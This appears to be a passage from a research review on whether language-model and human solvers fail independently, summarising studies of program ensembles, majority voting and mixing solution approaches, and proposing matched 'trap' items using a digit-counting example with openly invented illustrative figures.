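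Almeida and colleagues applied the same ideas to programs written by 14 language models and to older human programs from a contest site. They measured how many times less often a pair of programs fails together than a single program fails. If programs failed independently, each on a fraction *p* of tests, this improvement would be 1/*p*, which is shown in the last column below.

| Task and failure rate of single programs | Two human programs | Two model programs | One of each | Independence |
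|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 3*n* + 1 sequence, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Whether *m* divides *n*!, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Pairing a human program with a model program worked best on both tasks. In some groups of 3*n* + 1 programs, these pairs did better than they would have if their programs failed independently. On the divisibility task, however, they achieved less than 1% of the improvement that independent failures would give. Almeida and colleagues warn that estimates at very low failure rates can depend on a single remaining type of fault.

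Programs that language models wrote in different programming languages also tended to fail together less often. Almeida and colleagues conclude that changing the language changes how a model constructs its algorithm. But they didn't sort the programs by algorithm, and languages differ in how they read input and handle large numbers. The result supports varying the language but doesn't show that the programs used different routes.

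Nogueira and colleagues found less benefit from variety. They had groups of programs vote on each output, and counted a group as correct on a problem only if the majority passed every test. Average accuracy was 0.88 for single programs, 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. Groups of three from one model achieved 27% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 44% for groups from more than one model. The best pairing of models scored 0.97, below the best single model's 0.98, so adding a weaker evaluator for variety can do more harm than good.

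About two-thirds of the pairs of programs failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than expected. That doesn't show that similar reasoning produced them, because the expected figure is calculated as if all tests were equally hard, and Eckhardt and Lee showed that differences in difficulty alone can cause an overlap. The manual inspection is more informative, because it shows that programs can fail on different tests because of the same mistake. On a problem about whether values on a grid are connected, the 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of these programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of where the values were.

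### Covering more approaches with the same number of solutions

In the *Phrasing* study, Lee and colleagues controlled the number of approaches directly. They had each model solve problems by following separate plans, then formed sets of 4, 8 or 16 solutions that covered one, two or four approaches. The average quality of a single solution was the same however many approaches a set covered, so any gain had to come from combining approaches. The table shows how often a majority vote gave the correct answer.

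| Model | 16 solutions, 1 approach | 16 solutions, 2 approaches | 16 solutions, 4 approaches | 4 solutions, 4 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1% | 62.9% | 64.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0% | 51.4% | 57.4% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2% | 69.6% | 71.6% | 66.0% |

For all three models, four solutions using four approaches did about as well as sixteen using one. Varying the approach also helped when a separate scoring model, rather than a vote, chose among GPT-4o-mini's sixteen solutions. Accuracy rose from 72.6% with one approach to 78.8% with four. The chance that at least one of the sixteen was correct rose from 83.9% to 89.2%.

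Suppose one approach to a problem works 90% of the time and another works 10%. If one approach is chosen at random and used for four solutions, at least one solution is correct 67% of the time on average. If each approach is used for two solutions, that rises to 99%. Mixing would make no difference if both approaches worked half the time. The gains from mixing therefore suggest that an approach often fails repeatedly on a problem that another approach can solve.

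This is good evidence that errors can depend on the route, but it doesn't show that solvers made the same mistake. They may have been unable to carry out some of the plans, and Lee and colleagues don't report how often the wrong answers matched. All the solutions in a set also came from one model. The single-approach sets used an assigned plan, but a model's default might be the approach it does best, so switching from the default to a mixture could gain less than these figures suggest.

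The benefits were smaller when GPT-4o-mini proposed its own approaches. The accuracy of a majority vote over sixteen solutions rose only from 67.4% with one approach to 69.8% with four, and the gain from picking the best of sixteen was not statistically significant.

Alternatives also help only if the model can carry them out. Lee and colleagues trained one model to write three approaches and another to write a single approach in three formats. The three-approach model was 11.7 percentage points more accurate on problems whose alternative approaches were within the original model's ability. On 30 problems whose alternatives were beyond the original model's ability, the difference was 3.5 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 7.5.

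### Building matched items with and without a trap

To show that a trap causes a shared error, researchers need two versions of an item that allow the same routes, with the trap in only one version. Asking how many four-digit numbers *with four different digits* contain a 7 removes the trap from the four-digit problem. No such number can have two 7s, so adding the cases by position now gives the correct answer, 504 + 3 × 448 = 1848. The complement also gives 4536 − 2688 = 1848.

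The twin needs slightly harder arithmetic, so a simple comparison of error rates would mix the effect of the trap with a change in difficulty. An imposed-route test on both versions helps to separate them. These figures are invented:

| Version | Errors with casework | Errors with the complement |
|---|---|---|
| Any digits (trap on casework) | 34% | 6% |
| Four different digits (no trap) | 8% | 10% |

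The error rate for casework is 26 points higher in the version with the trap, while the rate for the complement is 4 points lower. The estimated effect of the trap is the difference between these changes, or 30 points. This estimate assumes that the harder arithmetic affects both routes equally.

The next step is to assign some pairs of evaluators to the same route and others to different routes, and count how often both give the same wrong answer. If traps cause shared errors, the excess among same-route pairs should appear in the version with the trap and largely disappear in the twin. A few choices make this test more informative:

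- **Put traps on different routes.** If casework always has the trap, the study may only show that the complement is safer. Half the items should have their trap on the usual default route and half on an alternative.
- **Give each error its own answer.** In the four-digit problem, 3700 points to double counting and 2439 to a mistake with the first digit. Two errors that produce the same number would be hard to tell apart.
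- **Test the trap first.** Frontier models would probably avoid one as simple as this. A pilot study can show whether a trap catches enough solvers for shared errors to be measurable.

Nogueira and colleagues' comparison of ordinary tests with edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, is the nearest existing substitute. Their score for shared failures rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases, but most of this rise may come from the larger number of edge-case tests. The score equals the correlation between two programs' failures multiplied by √(*T* − 1), where *T* is the number of tests. With 10 ordinary tests per problem and an average of 20.6 edge cases, the scores correspond to correlations of very roughly 0.68 and 0.77.

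### Errors that cross routes

Some errors don't depend on the route. If a solver reads "four-digit numbers" as including 0007, counting by complement gives 10,000 − 6561 = 3439. Casework by the first 7 also gives 1000 + 900 + 810 + 729 = 3439. Both calculations are sound but answer the wrong question, so their agreement doesn't show that the answer is right. If two evaluators each have an independent 20% chance of this misreading, both answer 3439 in 4% of cases, whichever routes they take. An ambiguous statement could make the shared error more common. A wrong input, such as a wrong population figure in the hairdresser estimates, has a similar effect.

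Almeida and colleagues' third task, printing the prime factors of *N*!, seems to have produced an error of this kind. On 98 of the 99 tests, more than 20% of the commercial models' programs failed, while the human programs failed at that rate on only four. Almeida and colleagues point to requirements such as the exact output format, which a program can get wrong whatever algorithm it uses. If that is the cause, asking the models for different algorithms would have helped little.

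Different mistakes can also cause failures on the same inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently unrelated logical errors produced correlated failures, because certain special cases were difficult in several parts of the solution. Two evaluators using different routes could both go wrong on a number that starts with 0, for different reasons.

Changing the route doesn't protect against a misreading, so researchers need to check separately how evaluators understood the problem. They can ask each evaluator to restate the problem before solving it, or to classify a few examples. Asking whether 0007 counts as a four-digit number would reveal the misreading before the evaluator starts either route.
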